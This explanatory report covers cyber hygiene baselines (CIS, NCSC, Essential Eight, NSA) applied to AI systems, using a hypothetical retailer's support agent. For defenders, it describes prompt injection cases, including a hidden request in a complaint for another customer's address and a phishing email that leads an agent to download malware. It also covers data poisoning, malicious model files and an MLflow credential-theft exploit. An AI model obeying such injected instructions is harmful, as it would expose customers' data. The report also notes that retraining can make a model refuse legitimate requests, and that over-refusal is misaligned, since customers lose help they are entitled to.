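# Basic cyber hygiene for AI systems, and how responsibility for AI security is shared

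## What cyber hygiene is and what makes up an AI system

Cyber hygiene is the set of routine security practices that every organisation should maintain. An organisation with good cyber hygiene knows which computers and programs it owns, installs security fixes soon after vendors release them, limits who can log in and what each person can access, and keeps backups.

An AI system such as a customer-service chatbot runs on ordinary computers and needs the same care as other software. It also has parts that older security checklists did not have to cover, such as a trained model and the text users enter. Several organisations usually share the work of running it. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third puts it to use, so deciding which practices the system needs also means deciding who carries them out.

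### Where the term came from

Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, usually gets the credit for the phrase "cyber hygiene". CyberSecurity Forum's *What is cyber hygiene?* traces it to his testimony to the US Congress on 23 February 2000, shortly after denial-of-service attacks had disrupted access to websites. In *Statement of Dr. Vinton G. Cerf*, Cerf (2000) told the Joint Economic Committee that the internet itself was largely secure. He thought most vulnerabilities came from the companies, governments, universities and individuals who used it without practising "good cyber hygiene".

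The phrase is at least twenty months older than that. Oram (1998) used it in a newspaper column, *Cyber Hygiene, Not Cyber Fortress Protects Our Networks*, which argued against top-down government control of network security. The column begins by listing who might be blamed for a break-in: the user who chose an obvious password, the administrators who let it pass, the manufacturer who never sent out a fix, and the organisation that relied too heavily on computers. Oram argued that security depends on "a combination of public policy and private care". One example is a flaw in the mail program sendmail, which the internet worm of 1988 exploited. Vendors could have fixed it by changing one line of code, but for years most did not.

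Cerf, then an executive at the telecoms company MCI WorldCom, was also speaking for a trade association that wanted as little regulation as practical. He placed most of the blame on users, while Oram spread it across users, administrators, vendors and government. People still have much the same argument about AI.

### What the main baselines require

Cyber hygiene started as a metaphor, but auditors could check for it once organisations began to publish baselines. A baseline is a minimum set of controls, and a control is a single security measure, such as requiring a second login factor.

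The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, maintains a list of eighteen "Critical Security Controls", each made up of specific actions called safeguards. According to CIS (2025), "cyber hygiene" once meant a subset of the first six controls, which organisations were to tackle in order. This proved too simple because small firms struggled with the early steps and never got to later ones such as backups, which they would need most after a ransomware attack (where criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment). CIS now selects safeguards from across the list instead. Its Implementation Group 1 (IG1), which it calls "essential cyber hygiene", contains the 56 safeguards that every organisation should apply. Another 97 belong to two more demanding groups. CIS chose safeguards for IG1 that a firm with little security expertise could manage, and aimed them at general attacks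 rather than attacks on a particular victim. IG1 includes no safeguards from the controls on network monitoring, application software security and penetration testing. The lack of application security safeguards matters more once a firm starts connecting AI models to its own programs.

Britain's scheme is shorter and has more numerical requirements. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the April 2026 edition of the requirements from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security update management, user access control and malware protection. A certification body assesses organisations that apply for a certificate. They must install a fix within 14 days if the vendor rates the flaw critical or high risk or does not disclose its severity, or if the flaw scores 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale. Staff must use a second factor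 to log in to cloud services. The new edition also states that applicants cannot leave cloud services out of the assessment. NCSC defines a cloud service as one that an organisation reaches over the internet through an account and that stores or processes its data, which fairly describes a rented AI model.

The eight measures in Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which the agency last revised in November 2023, are:

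- patching applications
- patching operating systems
- multi-factor authentication, meaning a second login factor
- restricting administrator privileges
- application control, so that only approved programs can run
- restricting Microsoft Office macros, the small programs inside documents
- hardening browsers and similar applications
- regular backups

An organisation aims for a maturity level from one to three, depending on the attackers it expects. Level one is meant to counter opportunists who use widely available tools against any victim they can find, and level three is meant to counter attackers who put real effort into a chosen target.

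The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) will soon replace the Essential Eight, and in June 2026 it opened consultation on a broader "Essentials" series. Chris Horlyck of the directorate told iTnews (*ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*) that the old controls predate widespread cloud computing and do not fit well with services that a customer and a provider run together. He also suggested a separate chapter on AI agents. Epic IT (2026), an Australian security-services firm, found on 14 September that the directorate had not yet published the final replacement and that the 2023 edition still applied.

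The newest of the four baselines is also the heaviest. The US National Security Agency wrote NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) for military networks, defence contractors and national security systems. It has four tiers, each building on the one before:

- Tier 0 is for immediate work. It has nine headings, among them a full network inventory, automated patching, phishing-resistant login, log collection, lists of approved software and a rehearsed plan for incidents.
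- Tier 1 adds planning for automated responses to attacks, and tests of whether the separate parts of a network really are separate.
- Tier 2 covers building those automated responses and trying them out in a controlled setting.
- Tier 3 consists of exercises in which a friendly team imitates an attacker.

NSA describes the Tier 0 actions as low in complexity, but a small company might find some of them complex, such as tuning the monitoring software on every device and continuously hunting for intruders.

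| Practice | CIS: IG1 | NCSC: Cyber Essentials | Australian Signals Directorate: Essential Eight, level one | NSA: Tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Devices and software | Advice only | Automated discovery every fortnight, as part of patching | Hardware, software, accounts and data flows |
| Patching | Monthly or more often | 14 days for serious flaws | 48 hours for critical flaws in online services; two weeks to a month for most other software | Immediately, with automation |
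| Second login factor | Remote, administrator and internet-facing logins | Always for cloud services; elsewhere where available | Online services, above all those with sensitive data | Everywhere, in phishing-resistant form |
| Administrator accounts | Separate accounts | Separate accounts | Separate accounts | Restricted, time-limited and audited |
| Secure settings | Yes | Yes | Browsers and Office macros | Yes, with automation |
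| Limits on what software runs | Anti-malware software | Anti-malware software or a list of approved programs | List of approved programs | List of approved programs |
| Firewalls or separate networks | Firewalls | Firewalls | No | Separate networks |
| Backups and recovery | Yes | Advice only | Yes, with test restorations | Recovery plans |
| Logs | Yes | No | No | Yes, in one central system |

The lists share a core of patching, a second login factor, limited use of administrator accounts, safe settings and some limit on which programs can run. NSA calls inventory foundational, while NCSC says it helps with all five of its controls but does not require it for a certificate. Much of the remaining difference reflects the attacker each body had in mind, so an organisation that claims "good cyber hygiene" tells its customers little unless it names the baseline it uses. Judging how well any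 of these lists works in practice requires evidence from breaches and insurance claims.

### A retailer's support agent and the parties behind it

A hypothetical mid-sized retailer uses AI to handle customer support by email and chat. Its AI system is an agent, meaning it can take actions through tools as well as produce text. The agent can look up names, addresses and orders in the customer database, and open, change and close cases in a ticketing tool.

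A developer trained the model the retailer uses and continues to release new versions. A platform provider hosts the model on its own servers and supplies the access keys and the software for running agents. The ticketing tool comes from another vendor, which connects it to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI systems find and call outside tools and data. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It is also an application developer, because its own engineers wrote the agent's instructions and connected the tools. Customers, and anyone pretending to be one, send messages straight into the system. Government agencies are less directly involved, but they publish baselines, and some can enforce rules.

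### The parts of the system

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It describes an agentic system as a language model plus tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. For security, it helps to divide the retailer's system into slightly smaller parts.

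| Part | In the retailer's case | Ordinary IT or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output | Files on the platform provider's servers | New, though ordinary file storage holds them |
| Training data: the material from which the developer derived the weights | Text that the developer collected | Ordinary data with a new effect |
| Prompts: the text that goes into the model | The retailer's standing instructions, plus each customer's message | New |
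| Retrieved documents: material that software looks up and adds to the prompt | The returns policy and old tickets | Ordinary files in a new role |
| Tools: programs that the agent can call | The database look-up and the ticketing tool | Ordinary IT with a new kind of user |
| Agent: the program that links the model to the tools and carries out the steps it selects | The support agent itself | New |
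| Machine identities: accounts, keys and tokens that software uses instead of a person | The keys that open the database and the ticketing tool | Ordinary IT |
| Hosting software | Servers, operating systems and code libraries | Ordinary IT |

The mixed entries need some explanation. A returns policy is a document like any other until the retailer's software pastes it into a prompt; after that, anyone who can edit the page can influence what the agent does. Something similar holds for training data. An attacker who alters it can change the behaviour of the finished model, an attack that security researchers call data poisoning. One remedy in earlier guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners is entirely traditional: keep a backup of the data, so that the organisation can restore a clean copy and retrain. (The guidance concedes that such backups can take a lot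 of resources.)

Prompts have no good counterpart in older IT. A well-built conventional program keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model receives the retailer's instructions and a stranger's email as a single stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the email, a technique called prompt injection. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that could lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

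They also describe a case much like the retailer's. An organisation sets up an agent to sort support tickets and fetch account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing what the component can reach, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request, so the attacker can reach sensitive account functions. Nothing separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

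The scenario involves an unvetted supplier, excessive access, stale permissions and a flat network, but no prompt injection. These failures would be familiar to anyone who investigated breaches before language models existed. The scenario is hypothetical, so it cannot show how often agents fail this way, but it explains why the agencies insist that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. The agencies also say that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems and that organisations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, advice that is hard to reconcile with letting an agent read every customer's address.

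### The CIS companion guides

CIS has gone furthest in working out how an existing baseline applies to each part of an AI system. On 20 April 2026, it released three companion guides with the security companies Astrix Security and Cequence Security (CIS, 2026). The guides add no new framework because CIS holds that its controls still apply, although AI systems behave differently from traditional applications. According to *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026), each guide goes through all eighteen controls, specifies how the safeguards apply to a system whose behaviour is not fully predictable, and uses the implementation groups so that a small firm can begin with the basics. Sander is an executive at Astrix, the principal author of the guides on language models and agents.

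CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) covers the model and the text that goes in and out of it. CIS judges that many safeguards carry over directly, including those on inventory, secure configuration, identity, logging, vulnerability management and suppliers. It also lists the risks that need fresh interpretation: prompt injection, poisoned documents, tools with too much access, and model updates made on the provider's schedule. For the retailer, this makes the returns policy a security matter, because the agent's software feeds it to the model.

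CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers what the system can do with a model's output, including planning, memory and the use of tools. A summary, CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, lists the main requirements, including a fixed list of permitted tools, access checks on every tool call and human approval for high-impact actions. CIS also distinguishes agents that run on a provider's systems from those that run on the enterprise's own systems or on a local device, because whoever runs the agent controls its memory and logs.

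CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) is devoted to the connection between agent and tools. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* spells out the central rule for this connection, which is that a request from a model is never an authorisation. If the retailer's agent requests the deletion of a customer record, the server or gateway in front of the database must decide whether to allow it, using fixed rules that do not depend on the model's output. CIS also warns of "rug pulls", in which the supplier of a trusted tool quietly changes what the tool can do after customers have connected it. In July, CIS (2026) followed up with a spreadsheet that helps teams assign the safeguards in all three guides and track their progress.

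Reinterpretation is a reasonable approach, and it saves a security team from maintaining two sets of rules, but CIS oversells it in places. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* says that organisations will need no additional skills or learning, a few paragraphs after it calls the central idea of CIS's language-model guide new to many teams. Sander argues that machine identities are where the risk from agents becomes a risk to the whole enterprise. Astrix has a commercial interest in this argument because it specialises in securing those identities, but the six government agencies reached much the same view. They warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations never change them, share them among agents or protect them poorly.

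### Protecting AI systems, and protecting everything else from AI

When officials recommend the basics for AI, some mean that the basics protect AI systems, such as the retailer's agent. Others mean that the basics protect everything else, such as the retailer's web shop and office laptops, from attackers who use AI. Both claims tend to appear under the heading of "AI security", but evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

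The US standards body NIST distinguishes them in a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025. The draft has three focus areas: "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Thwart" for resisting attacks that use AI, and "Defend" for using AI in one's own cyber defence. The retailer's agent falls under "Secure". Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes customer-service AI as one of NIST's examples. NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles, which makes sense because an attacker can use AI to attack an AI system.

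NSA's hygiene guide is mainly about thwarting attackers who use AI. The agency reports that it validated the guide's measures against AI-generated exploitation plans and AI-identified vulnerabilities. This is useful evidence that the measures work against such attackers, but it concerns networks and leaves open whether the same measures would protect a language model from a hostile prompt. In 2026, Australia's Department of Home Affairs similarly told government agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, and that they should apply the Essential Eight and the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual, according to the iTnews article *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The directorate has likewise described its advice on increasingly capable AI models as largely unchanged.

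One reason to believe this is that a patch closes a hole whether a person or a program found it. Patching speed is the weak point. The Australian advisory was a response to attack timelines that had shrunk from days to hours, and a 14-day patching deadline dates from when attacks were slower.

The claim that the basics protect AI systems is weaker. Suppose the retailer has patched every server and every employee logs in with a second factor. An attacker could still write to the support address with a complaint about a kettle and hide in the message an instruction to reply with another customer's address. This attack uses no unpatched flaw or stolen password, because the message arrives through the retailer's normal support channel. The basic rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs, does help here. If the agent's key opens only the records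 of the customer who wrote in, the agent can't retrieve another customer's address.

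## Keeping an inventory of AI systems, models, data and agents

An organisation cannot patch a program, restrict its access or put anyone in charge of it without knowing it exists. NSA therefore puts a complete inventory first among its immediate tasks. Sander likewise advises firms adopting the CIS guides to start with Controls 1 and 2, which cover listing devices and software. For AI, Sander would list the models, the agents, the programs at both ends of each MCP connection, and the credentials that connect them.

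An inventory also saves time when something goes wrong at a supplier. If researchers report a flaw in a code library, a firm with a complete list can look the library up instead of searching every system. Without one, the retailer would have to search all its systems if its ticketing vendor announced that attackers had tampered with the vendor's MCP server.

### Finding the AI systems

AI is often harder to find than a server because much of it arrives without anyone installing anything. It may be a website, a browser extension or a new feature in software the firm already pays for. A security team usually has to compare several records:

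- **Network logs** show which outside services the firm's computers contact. Traffic to a model provider suggests an AI tool, although it may not reveal what staff use it for.
- **Spending records**, including expense claims, reveal paid subscriptions and usage bills.
- **Single sign-on**, which lets staff open many services with one company login, keeps a list of the applications connected to it.
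- **Code repositories** contain calls to model providers, MCP settings and sometimes access keys that an engineer pasted in by mistake.

Agents need a further search because an engineer can start one on a laptop without buying anything or creating a new login. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* describes a tool that scans running processes, configuration files and repositories for unregistered agents. Microsoft says the tool fully covers the CIS safeguard on asset inventory. That seems generous, since a scan of a firm's own machines would miss an agent running on a vendor's servers.

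The retailer can easily find its support agent because its own engineers built it. If the search uncovers AI use the retailer didn't know about, it is more likely to be something like a marketing employee pasting customer lists into a free chatbot.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that people in an organisation use without its approval or knowledge. Two surveys from around the start of 2026 suggest that between a third and a half of employees use such tools. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and the US, and 49% said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 people in twelve countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, and found that up to one-third used AI without IT oversight (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees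 outpace workplace controls*).

WICPA's *Survey* (2025), from a Wisconsin accountants' body, reported a higher figure, with 59% of more than 1,000 US employees using unapproved tools, rising to 93% among executives and senior managers. Some of the difference between the figures probably comes from wording, since an IT department can know about a tool without having approved it. All three figures depend on what employees admit to, and a security vendor benefits from a high number. A third to a half is still a sensible working assumption for the retailer until it has checked for itself.

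Unapproved AI tools are hard to find. In BlackFog's survey, 58% of the people using them relied on free versions, which leave no invoice. Personal accounts also bypass single sign-on. Network logs are the best remaining record, but they don't cover phones on a mobile connection. The retailer could also ask its staff which tools they use, and promise not to punish honest answers.

Once it has found these tools, the retailer must decide whether to ban them or approve some. A ban would conflict with what many employees consider acceptable. In the BlackFog survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the employer offered no approved option, according to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026). Managers often tolerate unapproved use too. In a survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, three-quarters of shadow AI users admitted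 sharing possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools. Among those employees, 57% said their direct managers knew.

Approving tools looks like the better policy, but only if the tools are good enough. In the same survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, and just 33% said those tools fully met their needs. IDC (2025) found a similar pattern in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where 39% of employees used free AI tools at work and only 23% used tools their organisation provided. These findings cover habits and attitudes, so a stronger test would compare how much data leaks from similar firms after some block unapproved tools and others supply a good alternative. For now, the retailer would do best to approve a capable chatbot, tell staff which data they may put into it, and block the few services whose terms it cannot accept.

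### What an inventory entry contains

An ordinary software inventory lists each program's name, version, location and owner. An entry for an AI model needs more detail because the model's risk depends on where it is used and what it can access. A model that drafts product descriptions poses little risk to customers, but the same model poses a much greater risk if it is given access to the customer database.

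Each inventory entry should list the model and its version, the provider, the data the system can read, the tools it can call and its machine identities. It should also record the system's degree of autonomy, meaning how much it can do before a person has to approve. According to CIS, an agent often extends across identity systems, the machines it runs on, knowledge stores, connections to other software and monitoring systems, so an entry that says only "support chatbot" would leave out most of this information.

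The spreadsheet that CIS released in July 2026 has three main areas: asset visibility and governance, secure software and suppliers, and data protection. Teams can use it to match each safeguard to particular assets, systems and workflows, and to agree on who owns what.

An AI system's owner should be a named person with the authority to switch it off. A department is a poor choice because everyone in it can assume that a colleague is monitoring the system. Naming an owner inside the retailer gives the developer and the platform provider someone to contact, but it does not determine what those companies must do themselves.

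The retailer's full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers by email and chat |
| Owner | Head of customer support, with the lead engineer as technical contact |
| Model and version | The developer's general-purpose model, release of 14 September 2026 |
| Provider | The platform provider, which hosts the model on its own servers |
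| Standing instructions | Version 31, in the retailer's code repository |
| Data it can read | Customer messages; names, addresses and orders; the returns policy; old tickets |
| Tools it can call | Database look-up; ticketing tool, through the vendor's MCP server |
| Machine identities | Platform access key, database account and ticketing token, each with its storage place and expiry date but never the secret itself |
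| Degree of autonomy | Sends replies and opens, changes or closes cases without a person approving each step; cannot issue refunds |
| Memory and logs | Conversation history with the platform provider; record of tool calls with the retailer |
| Software components | Link to the list of code libraries in the retailer's own program |
| Known gaps | Training data and fingerprint of the model file: withheld. Hosting software: asked on 2 November, no answer yet |
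| Review | Last on 1 December 2026; next on 1 March 2027, or after any change |

Most of these fields can go out of date quickly. The retailer should review the entry whenever it changes the model or adds a tool or data source, and whenever the owner moves to another job. A quarterly review is too slow for the list of tools because, as CIS warns, MCP servers can be updated silently. A small program could check each day whether the tools the ticketing server offers match those in the entry, and alert the engineer if they differ.

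### The AI bill of materials

An inventory lists an organisation's systems, while an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the components of one system, including its models, datasets and software, with their sources and versions. The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components.

The most detailed government guidance came out in May 2026 from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries. Their "minimum elements" comprise 50 items in seven groups:

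- the record itself, such as its author, date and the software that produced it
- the system as a whole, including how data flows through it
- the models, including version, producer, training methods and licence
- the datasets, including origin, sensitivity and licence
- the infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware needed to run the system
- security measures and known vulnerabilities
- performance indicators, such as uptime and resistance to manipulation

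The agencies considered adding a field for a system's autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may address autonomy through safety rules. The retailer therefore has to add that field itself. The guidance creates no legal duty, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act.

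*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a list of minimum elements cannot serve as a minimum if none of it is mandatory. It also argues that some items, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. It proposes starting with a shorter list of names, versions, suppliers, licences and fingerprints for models and datasets. That would suit the retailer better, since a small team is more likely to maintain fifteen fields than fifty.

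In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seventeen partner organisations updated the general rules for what a software bill of materials should contain. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to AI software too but adds no fields specific to AI. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX was developed under the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX comes from the security nonprofit OWASP. Both formats can now describe models and datasets as well as code.

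AI bill of materials (AIBOM) formats can hold more information than is usually available about a model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The average AIBOM scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Licences appeared in 73% of records, datasets in 39% and technical limitations in 17%. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

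Several fields, including intended use and degree of autonomy, were empty in every record. This may be as much because the tool missed the information as because publishers left it out, since many model pages describe intended uses in ordinary prose. Either way, a buyer who generates an AIBOM automatically will get a file that looks complete but has large gaps.

Even a full AIBOM describes components rather than behaviour. Friedman and Leiserson note that an agent may start up for one task, act with someone's authority, call outside tools and then disappear. The bill of materials for the retailer's agent would list the ticketing tool, but the retailer would need logs to find out which tickets the agent closed on Tuesday.

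### What the provider does not disclose

The retailer can describe everything it built or connected, but it knows much less about the model. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and its history as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. The retailer also has no copy of the weights, so it cannot calculate a fingerprint for them. It may not know which libraries and hardware the platform provider uses.

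Blank fields are a bad way to record missing information, because a later reader cannot tell whether the provider refused to answer or nobody asked. Friedman and Leiserson want organisations to write down each "known unknown". CISA similarly requires an SBOM's author to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, and allows customers to treat the SBOM as incomplete if an essential part is withheld. The retailer's entry follows this rule under "Known gaps".

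Records can be useful even if they keep some information secret. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that an AIBOM refer to a dataset and include its fingerprint without exposing the data. The developer could later prove to an auditor that it had not swapped one dataset for another, but the retailer would still not learn what was in the data.

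Hosted services are also difficult to document because they change so often. CISA acknowledges that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer, but does not settle how often one should be produced. The retailer's best chance to get better answers is before it signs a contract. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to require an AIBOM or equivalent documentation from suppliers, and to look for models whose makers list their training data sources and known limitations.

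### Malicious model files

The retailer rents its main model, but its engineers may also download smaller ones. For example, an engineer might search Hugging Face for a tool to strip personal details from old tickets. In May 2026, that search could have led to a harmful download.

The security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Its description was copied almost word for word, but the main difference was an added instruction to run a script included with the files. The script first produced fake training output to look like a normal model loader. On Windows, it then fetched hidden commands from a public website, and these downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files.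 Stolen browser sessions can let an attacker into an account without the second login factor.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated these numbers, because almost all the likes came from accounts whose names looked machine-generated. The number of victims is therefore uncertain, but the repository's high ranking did not mean it was safe. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories, under another account, with nearly the same malicious loader. Hugging Face removed the fake filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

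The malware in that attack came through a script alongside the model, but attackers have also put malware in the model file itself. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes files, found by the security company ReversingLabs, that misused Python's "pickle" format. Pickle files can run code when a program loads them, and these gave attackers remote control of the victim's computer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends formats that store only weights and cannot execute code, and says these rarely have significant drawbacks. Following this advice would have blocked the pickle attack but would not have protected someone who ran the fake filter's script.

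### Checking where a model came from

Hashes and signatures help an engineer check that a downloaded model is the one its maker published. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes model signing, in which the publisher calculates a hash for every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. The engineer's software then recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

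Matching hashes show that the files agree with the list, while the signature shows who signed the list. An attacker can sign malware too, so the engineer must check that the signature belongs to the expected publisher. For example, a valid signature from "Open-OSS" would have been no reason to trust a file that was supposed to come from OpenAI.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a common method for signing any type of model, and some large publishers have adopted it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* confirms that the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue. Customers have been slower to check these signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that signatures still have to be checked manually when a server downloads a model, so busy teams can skip the check.

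A signature also covers only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and configuration files. An attacker can then change how the model behaves without altering any signed file. Signing the entire release, and checking the signature when the model runs, prevents this attack.

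Compression can also make it hard to verify where a model came from. Many people who run a model on their own hardware use a "quantized" copy, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Someone other than the original developer often makes that copy, so the developer's signature does not apply to it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly and so confirm that it came from the original weights.

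That zero is partly due to the file format, which has no place to record the settings of the computer that did the compression. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and recreated seven of eight files byte for byte. Better record-keeping would therefore solve much of the problem.

None of these checks can show that a model was safe when its maker published it. If someone poisoned the training data, the finished file will still carry a valid signature. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants organisations to test each version before use and keep a registry of the versions they have verified and approved. An engineer at the retailer who wanted a privacy filter would look in the registry first, and would have to wait for a colleague to test any filter not listed.

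## Patching AI software and updating models

Once the retailer has listed the parts of its support agent, it has to keep them up to date. "Patching" can mean that an engineer installs a new release of the software around the model, or that the developer retrains the model and releases a new version. It can also mean that someone changes the model's instructions or its filters, the programs that block certain messages and replies. Each job falls to different people and needs its own kind of test.

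### Software, models and filters

| | Software around the model | The model itself | Filters and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the retailer's case | Code libraries, the ticketing vendor's MCP server, the provider's hosting software | The developer's general-purpose model | The retailer's standing instructions, the provider's filters |
| Who can change it | Whoever runs the program, once its maker has released a fix | The developer; the retailer can only choose among the versions on offer | The retailer for its instructions, the platform provider for its filters |
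| How fast | Hours to weeks | Weeks or months for a new version; minutes to switch between existing ones | Minutes to hours |
| How to tell whether it worked | Check the version number and try the known attack again | Run many test messages, several times each | Replay the attack in different wordings, then check that ordinary messages still get through |

The software around a model consists of ordinary programs, including the serving software that loads the weights and answers requests, the MCP servers, and the experiment trackers engineers use to record how different versions of a system performed. The retailer can patch its own code, but the ticketing vendor has to patch the MCP server and the platform provider has to patch the serving software. The retailer can't check the provider's patching itself, so it has to ask the provider about it.

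Filters and instructions are the quickest to change, but attackers can often get around the change. Suppose an attacker hides a request for another customer's address in a complaint. Within minutes, an engineer could add a line to the standing instructions telling the model to ignore such requests, but the attacker could then reword the message or write it in another language. A filter that blocked every reply containing an address would be harder to get around, but it would also stop customers from finding out where their own parcels were going.

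Applying least privilege to the agent's database key is a more lasting fix because it helps no matter how the attacker words the message. The new instruction is still worth adding, since it gives the engineer time to restrict the key.

### The MLflow flaw

MLflow is an open-source program for tracking experiments with models and running agents. In August 2026, attackers began using a flaw in it to steal cloud credentials. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives its number as CVE-2026-64849 and its severity as 9.3 out of 10. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public numbering system for security flaws.)

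MLflow can send an automatic message, called a webhook, to another program's web address. It also has a test function that sends a trial message and returns the reply. An attacker could misuse this function as follows:

1. The attacker asks the MLflow server to test a webhook whose address looks harmless.
2. MLflow checks the address and approves it.
3. The attacker's website redirects MLflow to an internal address, which MLflow does not check.
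4. The internal address belongs to the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies credentials to programs running on that server.
5. MLflow returns the reply, including the credentials, to the attacker.

Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the default server did not require a login for any of this. The security company Rapid7 (2026) notes that an attacker needs valid credentials if the firm running the server has turned on MLflow's built-in login.

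The dates show how much time firms had:

- **31 July:** MLflow released version 3.15.0, which contains the fix.
- **2 August:** The flaw became public, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026).
- **17 August:** The flaw received its CVE number, and attacks began within hours.
- **19 August:** CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies two weeks to patch.

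A firm that installed every new release within 14 days would have installed this one by 14 August, three days before the attacks, but a firm that waited for a CVE number had only hours. The project's release list gave little sign that the update was urgent, because its highlights for version 3.15.0 are a registry for MCP servers, a smarter assistant and new evaluation tools.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's database, describes an earlier flaw in MLflow versions before 3.9.0, which did not check webhook addresses at all. Version 3.10.0 added a protection, but the redirect got around it. A higher version number therefore doesn't prove that the fix works. To find out, a tester has to try the attack and some close variants.

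Suppose the retailer's engineers run MLflow on a rented cloud server to compare drafts of the agent's instructions. Customers never use that server, so the engineers could easily leave it out of the agent's inventory entry. Robbie Mueller of the security firm ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that organisations may struggle to tell whether the flaw affects them if their inventories omit such systems. If the server's cloud account can read the customer database, an attacker could take the addresses without sending the agent any messages.

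After installing version 3.15.0, the retailer would also have to search its logs for signs of the attack and issue new credentials, because any stolen keys would keep working until someone replaced them.

MLflow was one of several cases. In early September, CISA expanded its list to include flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many model providers, and Starlette, a web framework common in AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

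### Why retraining is different from fixing a bug

Programmers could fix the MLflow flaw by changing the code that handled redirects, and a correct fix would block the same attack every time. A model has no equivalent piece of code to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together.

A developer can try to remove a weakness by training the model further on examples of the attack, paired with good responses. This adjusts the weights so that good responses become more likely for those examples and, if all goes well, for similar messages. The bad response becomes rarer but usually remains possible. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the attack, because the same weights contribute to both. For example, a model trained to refuse suspicious requests about addresses might start refusing legitimate requests from customers who have moved house.

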